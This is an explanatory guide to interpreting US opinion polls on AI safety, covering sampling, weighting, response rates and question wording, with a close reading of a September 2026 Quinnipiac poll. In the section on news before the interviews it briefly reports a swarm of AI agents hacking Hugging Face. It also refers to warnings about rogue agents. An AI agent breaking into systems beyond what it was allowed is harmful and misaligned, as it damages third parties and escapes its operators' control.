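# How to read American opinion polls on AI safety: guardrails, slowing development and trust in AI leaders

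## What is an AI safety poll, and who conducts them?

In an AI safety poll, a polling organization asks a sample of people about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments and companies should do about them. The questions cover both current harms, such as fraud or lost jobs, and future AI systems that might escape human control. Pollsters often ask about "guardrails", an everyday word for limits on AI systems, but seldom define it.

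American polls have mostly found worry about AI and support for rules. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that, a month earlier, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The reliability of such findings depends partly on how the pollster produced them.

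### From a population to a published percentage

A poll's population is the group whose opinions the pollster wants to know, such as all American adults, registered voters, or "likely voters", the people the pollster expects to vote in the next election. Nobody can interview the whole population, so the pollster interviews a sample, often of one or two thousand people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains why so few people are enough by quoting the American polling pioneer George Gallup's analogy that one spoonful is enough to tell how a pot of soup tastes.

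Choosing people at random helps a sample resemble the population. In a probability sample, the pollster draws at random from a list or range of numbers covering nearly the whole population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac uses random digit dialing, in which interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, worked with the polling firm Ipsos, which recruits a standing online panel by sampling home addresses. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up themselves to take online surveys. Probability samples are the exception in this field. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database made up mostly of academic studies and found that only 18% of 112 studies had used one.

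The people who answer a poll, called respondents, never match the population exactly. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population figures, usually from the Census. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents. The pollster can count each respondent under 30 twice (20 divided by 10) and each older respondent about 0.89 times (80 divided by 90).

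A poll's result depends partly on chance, because a different random sample would have included different people. The margin of error is how far a pollster expects this chance variation to move a result in either direction, usually with 95% confidence. In Quinnipiac's example, if a candidate has 40% support in a poll with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the candidate's true support is probably between 37% and 43%. The margin doesn't account for other sources of error, such as a slanted question.

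The public sees a poll's topline, the overall percentage for each answer before any breakdown by group. A typical example is the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), published by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. The polling firm Morning Consult gathered the results from 1,800 registered voters in December 2025. Of these voters, 607 (34%) strongly agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities" and 632 (35%) somewhat agreed, while 19% disagreed and 11% had no opinion. A headline writer would add the first two figures and report that 69% agree, which is fair, although about half of that group only somewhat agreed.

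Leaving out an answer can mislead readers more than adding two together. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example in which 43% of people, the largest group, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks than benefits, and 14% saw more benefits than risks. If a report leaves out the 43%, readers see only that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one.

Most pollsters also publish separate figures for subgroups of the sample, such as Republicans or adults under 30. Each subgroup contains fewer people than the whole sample, so its figures vary more by chance.

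### Attitudes, preferences and priorities

An attitude is what a person feels or believes about something, such as that AI is worrying or that the people who make it don't deserve trust. A policy preference is support for, or opposition to, something a government might do. A priority is where a person ranks an issue among others. Political researchers use the word "salience" for how much an issue matters to people when they judge politicians or vote, as distinct from which side they take.

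One press release can report both attitudes and preferences. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, reports two attitudes: 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also reports a preference, with 86% saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. The preference need not follow from the attitudes, because people can want a rule from an institution they doubt. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes a Fox News telephone poll of registered voters from April 2023. In that poll, 76% said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 39% had a great deal of confidence, or some, in its ability to do so properly.

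Priorities are even easier to misread, because a majority can be concerned about an issue that ranks low among the public's concerns. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) noted high support for regulation, but also that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. When Fox News asked voters that year how concerned they were about each of 16 issues, 56% were concerned about AI, which ranked thirteenth. These figures are old for this subject, and AI has since entered election campaigns.

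Some newer questions can be mistaken for measures of priority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, a write-up of polling for the Rainey Center, reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and job protection. Neither question makes voters choose between AI and other issues, so a voter could call an AI plan essential and still vote based on grocery prices.

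Headlines add to the confusion between attitudes and votes. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) sounds like a story about votes, but the summary beneath the headline describes an attitude, growing concern about the environmental effects of AI.

Pollsters rarely ask what people would do about AI. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of questions were about what people know or think about AI, 4% about how they feel and 7% about how they behave.

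### Who runs the polls and who pays

Often one organization pays for a poll and another interviews people. The polling firm YouGov has worked for academics at Oxford, for CBS News and for a group that campaigns for AI regulation, so readers can infer little from its name about who chose the questions.

Several universities run their own polls on AI, including Quinnipiac University, the University of Massachusetts and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Quinnipiac pays for its poll in full and runs it from its marketing and communications office, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. The poll began in 1988 as a marketing professor's class project and went national in 2001. It does no work for candidates or political organizations. The university gets its name in the news, which gives it some reason to like a striking result and a strong reason to avoid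 an embarrassing one. Academic surveys sometimes depend on outside grants, in which case the funder's interests matter too.

News organizations usually hire or partner with a research firm. The Associated Press works with NORC, CBS News with YouGov, and ABC News and *The Washington Post* with Ipsos. Fox News has long run its own poll. News organizations want a timely story, ideally about something that has changed or that divides people. Partners can also shape the topic. For example, the AP-NORC poll behind the PBS headline focused on AI's environmental effects, and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago helped make it.

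Advocacy groups conduct polls to persuade people. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023, and the progressive group Demand Progress both want tighter control of AI. So does the AI Policy Institute, which AI Impacts labels a "pro-caution advocacy organization". The most prominent finding in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is that likely voters choose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. Such a result is most useful to the institute if it is large and similar in both parties, because the institute can then present it to any member of Congress. The institute's *New Polling* also reports on voters in toss-up House districts and states with competitive Senate races, where politicians have the most to lose. These aims do not make the numbers wrong. The institute publishes its toplines and subgroup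 tables, and it concedes that the size of its majority depends on the question.

Companies that build AI, and groups that represent them, have reason to prefer findings that people use the technology, expect good from it, or fear that other countries will overtake the United States. A think tank may share some of that outlook without representing any company. *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that studies innovation policy, describes a survey of more than 2,000 adults by the firm Public First. Respondents split closely over whether AI would make their own lives and careers better or worse.

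The headlines "Americans divided," from ITIF, and "the AI safety majority," from the AI Policy Institute, can both be accurate because the first is based on what people expect AI to do and the second on what they want the government to do. The framing also differs. Public First's site presents policymakers' choice as speeding up innovation for its benefits or slowing it down to limit risks, which leaves little room for someone who wants safety rules but has no view on speed.

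A sponsor can therefore skew the public record without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which results to publish. AI Impacts warned that Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, and Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, may have agendas and may decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results. If many groups did this, the published polls would lean to one side even if each was accurate.

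In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data that *The New York Times* and other compilers of election polls had picked up (Innovating for the Public Good, *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*, 2026). Those polls concerned election races, but the case is a good reason to check who produced any poll. At a minimum, a pollster should publish its questionnaire and describe its method. Quinnipiac is also a charter member of the Transparency Initiative, through which the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, promotes disclosure of methods.

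### From one survey to many

Pollsters asked about AI before most people had a firm idea of it. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, only 19% of respondents expected artificially intelligent machines to help jobs and the economy. The first broad academic study of how Americans wanted AI governed was Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for the research.

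According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel and kept the 2,000 who best matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted them on those characteristics, as well as region and 2016 presidential vote.

The best-known result is that 82% agreed that AI, robots or both require "careful management", and 6% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe took the statement from a European Union survey, in which 88% had agreed. The statement is easy to accept because it mentions no rule, regulator or trade-off. Many of those who agreed did not oppose developing AI. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% of respondents supported developing it, 22% were opposed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Respondents also ranked AI low among 15 global risks, both in likelihood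 over the next ten years and in impact.

Respondents trusted university researchers most to develop AI, with 50% expressing a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them. The US military came next at 49%. Technology companies as a category got 44%, but more than four in ten respondents had no confidence at all in Facebook, whose Cambridge Analytica data scandal had been in the news that spring. Asked about managing AI in the public interest, 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, and 26% had that much in the federal government. Zhang and Dafoe found that people's trust in the various institutions did not predict whether they supported developing AI.

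People also had different technology in mind when they answered questions about AI in 2018. Most respondents asked about "AI" knew that virtual assistants and driverless cars used it, but most assumed that Google Translate and Netflix recommendations did not. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass audience, came out only at the end of 2022.

Polling then grew quickly. The AI Impacts list reached 45 surveys by January 2024, only about ten of them from before 2023. Opinion may not have changed as quickly. When Monmouth repeated its 2015 questions in January 2023, 41% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in the earlier poll.

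In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that regularly tracked American attitudes to AI. Repeated surveys soon became more common. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a university project that surveyed 4,767 people in November 2024 and has since returned to the subject. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) uses questions asked in April, August and November 2025. Quinnipiac published AI polls in April 2025 and in March and September 2026, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares answers from two surveys less than six months apart.

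The longest of these series already shows a change in attitude. In June 2026, 52% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Newer series need more time to show such changes. Epoch AI (2026) started a monthly tracker in the fall, but it changed several questions from its March and July polls, so some comparisons can start only with the tracker's first wave.

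## What did the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 ask and find?

Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll spoke to 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. The margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. The university published the results on 30 September, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Its schools of computing and business collaborated on the poll, and professors from both comment on the results in the press release.

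### The news before the interviews

The interviews followed a summer of bad news about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes a series of security breaches. In July, a swarm of agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Such incidents led Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to promise to slow development of the most advanced models and to call for stricter safeguards.

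The Associated Press reported that other AI executives also wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Respondents who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down were therefore agreeing with people who run some of those companies, which probably made the answer easier to give.

Nobody can tell how much the news affected the answers, because Quinnipiac's releases of April 2025 and March 2026 contain no results on human survival, trust in AI company leaders, guardrails or independent standards to compare with the September figures. The answers also can't be reactions to the voluntary safety agreement between Trump and AI executives, because Trump announced it on 29 September, two days after the interviews ended.

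### Danger, harm and trust

For three of the questions, respondents chose from four graded answers. In each case about 2% chose none of them.

| Subject | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned: 38% | Somewhat concerned: 35% | Not so concerned: 14% | Not concerned at all: 11% |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot: 3% | Some: 21% | Not so much: 29% | None at all: 45% |
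| Importance of the United States establishing guardrails for AI | Very important: 74% | Somewhat important: 17% | Not so important: 3% | Not important at all: 4% |

The survival question measures concern about a threat that, in the release's wording, future AI systems "could potentially" pose. Someone who thinks the danger is real but unlikely can honestly answer "somewhat concerned", so the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned have not predicted a catastrophe.

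The release introduces that 73% with a reference to recent warnings about "rogue AI agents". But asked in the same poll which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. Since 73% were concerned about survival and only 33% chose agents, at least 40% of all respondents were concerned about survival but didn't name agents as their greater worry. Some of them may have been thinking of a war or a terrorist attack in which people use AI. The question didn't measure how worried respondents were about either danger.

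When the poll asked about their own day-to-day lives, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, 34% expected more good than harm, and 13% had no opinion. This majority is far smaller than the one concerned about human survival. Some of the 34% must also be concerned about survival, because only 25% of respondents said they were not.

Only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Respondents were asked about the leaders as a group, so the results don't show whether trust differed for those who were asking for a slowdown that month.

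### Rules, speed and competition

The guardrails question produced the poll's largest majority, 91%, and most of those people chose the strongest answer. It was also among the least demanding questions, since it covered only whether guardrails are important. The poll then asked a more specific question, whether respondents supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favor and 9% against. Because the wording mentions a slowdown, respondents could not assume the standards had no downside. But they could choose only support or oppose, so the 86% includes both lukewarm and firm supporters.

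A third question asked respondents to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of AI innovation. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% considered safety more important and 14% put innovation first.

On the pace of development, respondents heard four options for what AI companies in the United States should do and picked the one closest to their own thinking. Of the respondents, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no opinion.

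On the question about independent standards, 86% would require them even if that slowed development, while 77% chose slowing or stopping when asked directly about pace. So at least 9% of respondents would accept slower development to get the standards but did not pick slowing or stopping as the best course.

According to Claims Journal, 69% of respondents agreed that it is important to stay ahead of China in AI, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. Since 77% wanted American companies to slow down or stop, at least 46% must have given both answers. Those people may believe that the American lead is large enough for companies to slow down without losing it, or that China would slow down too. They may also never have considered the two goals together, since the poll did not make them choose. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank competition with China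 against safety.

The October AP-NORC poll gives a better idea of the ranking because it asked how important several goals should be to the government. The Associated Press reported that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them.

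Quinnipiac also asked about a data center in the respondent's own community, and 72% were opposed. In its March poll, 65% were opposed and 24% in favor, and interviewers read the opponents a list of three possible reasons. Electricity costs were part of the reason for 72% of the opponents (about 47% of all adults), water use for 64% and noise for 41%. Supporters also had practical reasons, with 77% citing jobs and 53% tax revenue. The opponents' three reasons would apply to a data center that wasn't used for AI, so their opposition is not evidence of worry about AI safety.

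### What is lost when four answers become two

Quinnipiac's releases usually lead with the sum of the two answers on each side of a scale, which can hide the difference between weak and strong answers. In its September release, Quinnipiac says that a vast majority "do not have trust" in AI company leaders, and Claims Journal writes that 74% didn't trust them. But that 74% includes the 29% who answered "not so much", which is weak trust rather than none. The two middle answers, "some" and "not so much", together account for 50% of respondents, so it would be just as accurate to report that half of Americans have limited trust in AI's leaders. Tamilla Triantoro, one of the professors quoted in the release, more accurately describes the 74% as having "little or no trust".

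Adding answers together also hides how strongly people hold their views. The totals for concern about survival and distrust of leaders are almost the same, 73% and 74%, but the strongest answer accounts for 52% of the first group and 61% of the second. Among supporters of guardrails, it accounts for 81%. The three totals show that guardrails had the largest majority, but not that its supporters were also much more emphatic.

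Combining "very" and "somewhat" concerned can also make differences between groups look smaller. In the March Quinnipiac University poll, 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats were very or somewhat concerned about AI, a gap of 11 points. But only 28% of Republicans were very concerned, compared with 49% of Democrats, a gap of 21 points. Anyone who wants to present AI as an issue that unites the parties will prefer the combined figures.

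The problem is worse when the answers are different policies instead of degrees of one feeling. Claims Journal reports that nearly eight in ten favored slowing or stopping AI development. That matches the 77%, but a company that slows down, unlike one that stops, is still building more powerful systems. Similarly, in the March poll, 38% wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 45% wanted it to require disclosure, and 11% wanted no regulation. One could report that 83% want federal rules, or that a ban lacks majority support. Congress would have to choose between a ban and disclosure, and the 83% figure doesn't show how many people support each.

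Poll answers need interpretation even when the full response scale is shown. In April 2025, 75% of respondents said they could trust information generated by AI only some of the time or hardly ever. In the Quinnipiac University Poll release, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, called this "a healthy amount of skepticism". In March 2026 the figure was 76%, and that month's release described it as low trust in AI. About half of respondents in both polls chose "only some of the time", which may reflect sensible caution.

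### What comes first in the release

Quinnipiac put human survival in the headline and opening paragraph of its September release. Five other majorities in the poll were larger: those that favored guardrails, independent standards, safety over innovation, and slowing or stopping AI development, and the one that distrusted AI company leaders. The survival figure is the most dramatic, and news editors are likely to notice it first.

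The release says that 73% are "concerned" about a "potential threat", while the International Business Times headline says that almost three in four "fear" that AI could threaten human survival. Nearly half of those people had said they were only somewhat concerned, which few people would call fear. The article itself begins with the support for safeguards, as does the Claims Journal article, whose headline doesn't mention survival.

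A poll's release may present results in a different order from the interview. Quinnipiac's March release opened with how many people use AI tools, but interviewers had started the subject by asking how much people felt they knew about AI, then how excited and how concerned they were. The September release is therefore not evidence that respondents heard about human extinction first and then gave gloomier answers to everything else. A reader needs the numbered questionnaire to check the order.

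### How the answers compare with earlier polls

The two earlier polls covered more of everyday life. In March Quinnipiac asked about medical scans, AI bosses, fake videos and military targeting, among other things. The AI questions began at number 16 in that poll and at number 18 in April 2025. Respondents had therefore already spent some time on the telephone answering questions about other subjects, and the mood those questions put them in may have affected their answers about AI.

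Both times the interviewer started with the same definition of AI, "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", and gave creating text and images and making decisions as examples. This gave people who had paid little attention to AI a basis for answering. In March, 34% of adults said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% said "hardly anything". The definition also brought to mind chatbots and automated decisions, which are quite different from a swarm of agents breaking into a company.

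All three Quinnipiac polls asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in daily life. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm, 38% expected more good and 18% had no opinion. By March 2026 the figures were 55%, 34% and 11%, and in September they were 53%, 34% and 13%. Between the first two polls, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7. It looks as though many undecided people came to expect more harm, but Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so the polls can't show who changed their minds.

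Almost nothing changed between March and September, and the 2-point drop in expected harm could easily be due to chance. This is a little surprising after the summer's breaches. One possible explanation is that people heard about the agents and saw them as a danger to humanity, while their expectations for their own lives depended on other things, such as work and money. Expectations varied with income in April 2025, when the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 59% of people in households earning less than $50,000 a year expected more harm and 26% expected more good. In households earning more than $200,000, 30% expected more harm and 60% expected more good.

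Opposition to a local data center did grow between March and September, from 65% to 72%. Other questions allow a comparison of the first two polls:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (employed adults) | 21% | 30% |
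| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
| Businesses are not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | 73% | 76% |
| Can trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever | 75% | 76% |

The largest change was on jobs. The trend sheet from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) lists both results under the same question wording, which is worth checking for before comparing two polls. Views on regulation changed less, perhaps because more than two-thirds of the public already thought in April 2025 that the government was doing too little. For the regulation question, the release reports only "enough" and "not enough", so a person who thinks the government regulates AI too much has no answer that fits.

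Some questions look like repeats but are worded differently. In April 2025, 59% of respondents said AI would do more good than harm in "medical advances", and 24% said more harm. In March 2026 the question was about "health care" instead, and 43% expected more good and 45% more harm. The new wording, rather than a loss of faith in medical AI, could account for the whole difference. Health care includes insurance companies and hospital bills as well as new treatments, and in the April 2025 poll 71% said they would not be comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims.

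Even Quinnipiac's own comparisons need care. In its March release, Quinnipiac reported that the share of people who have never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. In April 2025, "never" was one of four answers to a question about how often people used the tools. In March, people heard a list of activities and had to volunteer that they had never used the tools. People are less likely to give an answer that the interviewer hasn't offered, so the new format may explain part of the fall. Part of it may also be real, since the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%.

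The results on AI's leaders differ most. In April 2025 Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. 5% said yes, 37% said no, and 54% said they didn't know enough to say. In September 2026 it asked how much trust respondents had in the leaders of AI companies, and only about 2% didn't choose an answer. The change in question is a likelier reason for much of the difference than anything people learned about these leaders in the 17 months between the polls. A person can distrust a group of executives on general principles but needs some knowledge to judge whose interests they serve.

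Respondents also expressed uncertainty about AI when asked about the political parties. A day before the AI release, the Quinnipiac University Poll published results on which party registered voters thought would do a better job on each of seven issues. On AI, 42% chose the Democrats, 29% chose the Republicans, 13% volunteered that there was no difference, and 16% had no opinion. On each of the other six issues, which included health care and immigration, between 4% and 6% had no opinion.

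## Who is interviewed, and do they represent the country?

Quinnipiac's September poll interviewed 1,202 people to represent more than 260 million American adults. How well they do so depends on how Quinnipiac found them and on who didn't answer the phone.

### How Quinnipiac finds its respondents

The Quinnipiac University Poll finds people to interview by buying randomly generated telephone numbers from Dynata, a company that supplies survey samples, according to the poll's *Methodology*. Langer Research Associates' *Methodology* describes how another supplier generated numbers for ABC News, which used random digit dialing from 1981 to 2023. For cell phones, the supplier listed the blocks of 100 consecutive numbers that could include cell phones, selected blocks at regular intervals from a random starting point, and added a random two-digit ending to each. This method is as likely to pick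 an unlisted number as a listed one.

Quinnipiac publishes a methodology sheet for each poll because the details can change. In May 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) interviewed 1,316 adults, 1,184 on cell phones and 132 on landlines. In July, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported results for 963 registered voters, 847 on cell phones and 116 on landlines. Both polls left out Alaska and Hawaii. Neither sheet covers the September poll, which may have used a different mix of phones or different weighting.

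Live interviewers, some of them students, dial the numbers by hand from 5 to 9 p.m. on weekdays and at additional hours on weekends. They try an unanswered number at least three times. Without these repeat calls, the sample would include too many people who are often at home and free to talk.

Several adults may share a landline, and the same person may always answer it. The interviewer therefore asks for the adult with the next birthday. Birthdays are unrelated to opinions about AI, so this amounts to choosing an adult in the household at random. A cell phone usually belongs to one person, so interviewers don't need the rule for cell phone calls.

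Some adults have no chance of being selected. Langer Research Associates estimated that 3.2% of adults had no telephone, 1.5% spoke neither English nor Spanish, and 0.9% were prisoners or other people in institutions without phone access. Allowing for overlap between these groups, the ABC polls covered about 95% of adults.

Quinnipiac then weights the interviews. In May and July it matched the sample to Census figures on region, gender, age, education and race, and to a federal health survey's estimates of how many households have a landline, a cell phone or both. It also weighted to the 2024 presidential result and to party identification, using its own recent polls to set the party target. If Republicans had been avoiding Quinnipiac's calls for months, its target for Republicans would also be too low, although weighting to the 2024 vote should correct part of the error. In its general account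 of its methods, Quinnipiac says only that party and past vote "may also be used", so it is unclear whether it used them in September.

The party mix of a sample matters less on AI than in an election poll. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold that view. A sample with 5 points too many Democrats and 5 points too few Republicans would overstate the share of adults who think so by about 1 point. On a question about which party should control Congress, the same imbalance would add almost 5 points to the Democrats' share.

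### Panels, voter files and volunteers

The AP-NORC poll that Labow describes ran from 24 to 28 September, almost the same days as Quinnipiac's, but its 2,140 respondents came from AmeriSpeak, a standing panel. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), written for a July poll, explains how the panel works. NORC randomly selects households from a list covering about 97% of the household population and recruits them by mail, email, telephone and home visits. For each survey, it draws a random sample of panel members and offers them a small payment. In the July poll, 1,112 people answered on the web and 53 by telephone. People cannot volunteer to join AmeriSpeak or KnowledgePanel, the Ipsos panel that Epoch AI used.

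Fox News samples from a voter file, a list of registered voters. Fox News (2026) reports buying the list from a data company called Aristotle and calling each unanswered number about six times on average. It also texts some voters a link that works only once, so recipients can't pass it around. In its April poll, Fox News (2026) interviewed 635 voters on cell phones and 116 on landlines, and another 250 answered online after a text. A voter file misses everyone who isn't registered, and a pollster can't call voters whose entries have no phone number.

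YouGov's panel is opt-in, but for each survey it keeps the members who best match the population, as in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) describes an October poll for the University of Massachusetts Lowell in which YouGov matched people to a model of the electorate built from Census and election survey data. Matching gives the right number of, say, older women with college degrees. But these women all chose to take online surveys, and may differ from other older women with degrees in ways that YouGov did not match.

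The AI Policy Institute also uses web panels. For *AI Toplines* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days in June. It weighted their answers by demographics, 2024 vote and whether they had passed attention checks, which are questions used to spot people who aren't reading.

Pollsters of both kinds use the word "representative". CBS News (2026) calls the 2,064 adults in its May YouGov poll "nationally representative", and the Program for Public Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland writes of "representative non-probability samples". In such cases the word means the sample resembles the population on the traits the pollster adjusted for. Readers can't tell from it how people got into the sample. They can't tell from the supplier's name either, since the company Dynata supplied some of the Maryland program's online volunteers and also generates Quinnipiac's random telephone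 numbers.

| Poll | Population | Where respondents came from | How they answered | Political weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, May 2026 | Adults | Random telephone numbers | Live caller | Party and 2024 vote |
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | Adults | Panel recruited from random households | Mostly web | 2024 vote |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Registered voters | Voter file | Live caller or web | Not by party |
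| CBS News, May 2026 | Adults | Panel of volunteers | Web | 2024 vote |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely voters | Panels of volunteers | Web | 2024 vote |

Very different samples have shown similar support for AI rules. Large majorities of both the adults Quinnipiac reached by random dialing and the AI Policy Institute's online volunteers favored safety standards. The two polls asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable. But telephone samples and web panels are prone to different errors, so sampling errors are unlikely to have produced both majorities.

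### Adults, registered voters and likely voters

Quinnipiac reported its September AI results for all adults, but its results on control of the House, published a day earlier, were for registered voters. It interviews adults whether or not they are registered because it weights its results to Census figures, which describe all adults.

Likely voters are harder to identify, because nobody knows for certain who will vote. Quinnipiac uses screening questions, which can cover whether people intend to vote, have voted before, and follow the campaign closely. In the Lowell poll, YouGov used three such questions to give likely voters slightly more weight.

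Polls of registered or likely voters leave out many adults. In a July 2026 poll by Marquette Law School (2026), more than one adult in six was not registered to vote and only about 53% counted as likely voters. Those left out tend to be younger and less interested in politics. In Quinnipiac's May sample of adults, 13% did not call themselves a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, compared with 8% of the registered voters in July.

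Polling only likely voters changes the overall result by less than the gap between likely voters and other adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85% of likely voters and 75% of other adults support a safety rule. If likely voters are 53% of adults, then about 80% of all adults support the rule, 5 points lower than among likely voters. Candidates will care more about the likely-voter figure, even though the rule would apply to everyone.

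### What weighting can and cannot repair

This example of weighting uses invented numbers. A pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a safety rule, and people with college degrees are much more willing to answer.

| Group (invented) | Share of population | Respondents | Weight | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 40% | 600 | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 | 90% |
| No college degree | 60% | 400 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 | 70% |

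Before weighting, 540 of the 600 people with degrees and 280 of the 400 without support the rule, so support is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. After weighting, the 600 people with degrees count as 400 and the 400 without count as 600. Support is then 360 plus 420, which is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%.

Pollsters have to match the sample to the population on several traits at once, and correcting one can upset another. If the respondents without degrees are mostly older, for example, giving them more weight makes the sample too old. Pollsters often handle this by raking, in which a computer adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the traits are close to their targets. Langer Research Associates also set limits, so that no respondent in the ABC polls counted for less than 0.2 or more than 6 people. Without an upper limit, one unusual person from a group with few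 respondents could move the result.

The correction works only if the people who answered resemble the people in their group who did not. Suppose that 300 of the 400 respondents without degrees follow news about AI, and 240 (80%) of those 300 support the rule. Of the 100 who don't follow it, 40 (40%) support the rule. Overall support among respondents without degrees is then 70%, as in the table. But if only half of all people without degrees follow AI news, their true support is 60%, and support in the whole population is 72%. The weighted poll still gives 78%, because the pollster gave every respondent without a degree the same weight of 1.5. To correct this, the pollster would need to know how many people follow AI news, which the Census doesn't measure.

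Use of AI poses the same difficulty. In November 2025, 21% of adults told NORC that they used AI daily for personal activities, and 38% said they never did. Regular users and people who avoid AI may well view it differently, but none of the pollsters in the earlier table lists AI use among its weighting variables. Any bias could go either way, since a strong interest in AI may come from enthusiasm or fear.

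Most of the national polls here cover many subjects, so people who agree to take part usually don't know that AI will come up and can't be joining because of it. Quinnipiac's callers asked about other subjects before AI in both earlier polls, and AmeriSpeak combines questions from several clients in one survey. The samples can still overrepresent people who like giving their opinions.

### When most people do not respond

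The response rate is the share of people in the chosen sample who complete the survey. For a panel, the calculation must also count people who refused to join the panel. In the July AmeriSpeak survey, the recruitment rate was 24.9%, and 29.7% of the panel members selected completed the survey. Multiplying the two gives a response rate of 7.4%.

Response rates for telephone polls are no higher. The Pew Research Center's fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Quinnipiac did not publish a response rate in its May or July methodology sheet. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation reports 7.6% for its national survey on AI, but this isn't comparable to AmeriSpeak's 7.4%, because the program invited people who had already volunteered for online panels and its rate doesn't account for everyone who never signed up.

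A low response rate skews a poll only if the people who respond differ in opinion from those who don't. The error equals the share who did not respond multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Suppose 80% of respondents support a rule and 75% of nonrespondents would have supported it. With a response rate of 7.4%, the poll overstates support by 4.6 points (0.926 times 5). Doubling the response rate would reduce the error only to about 4.3 points.

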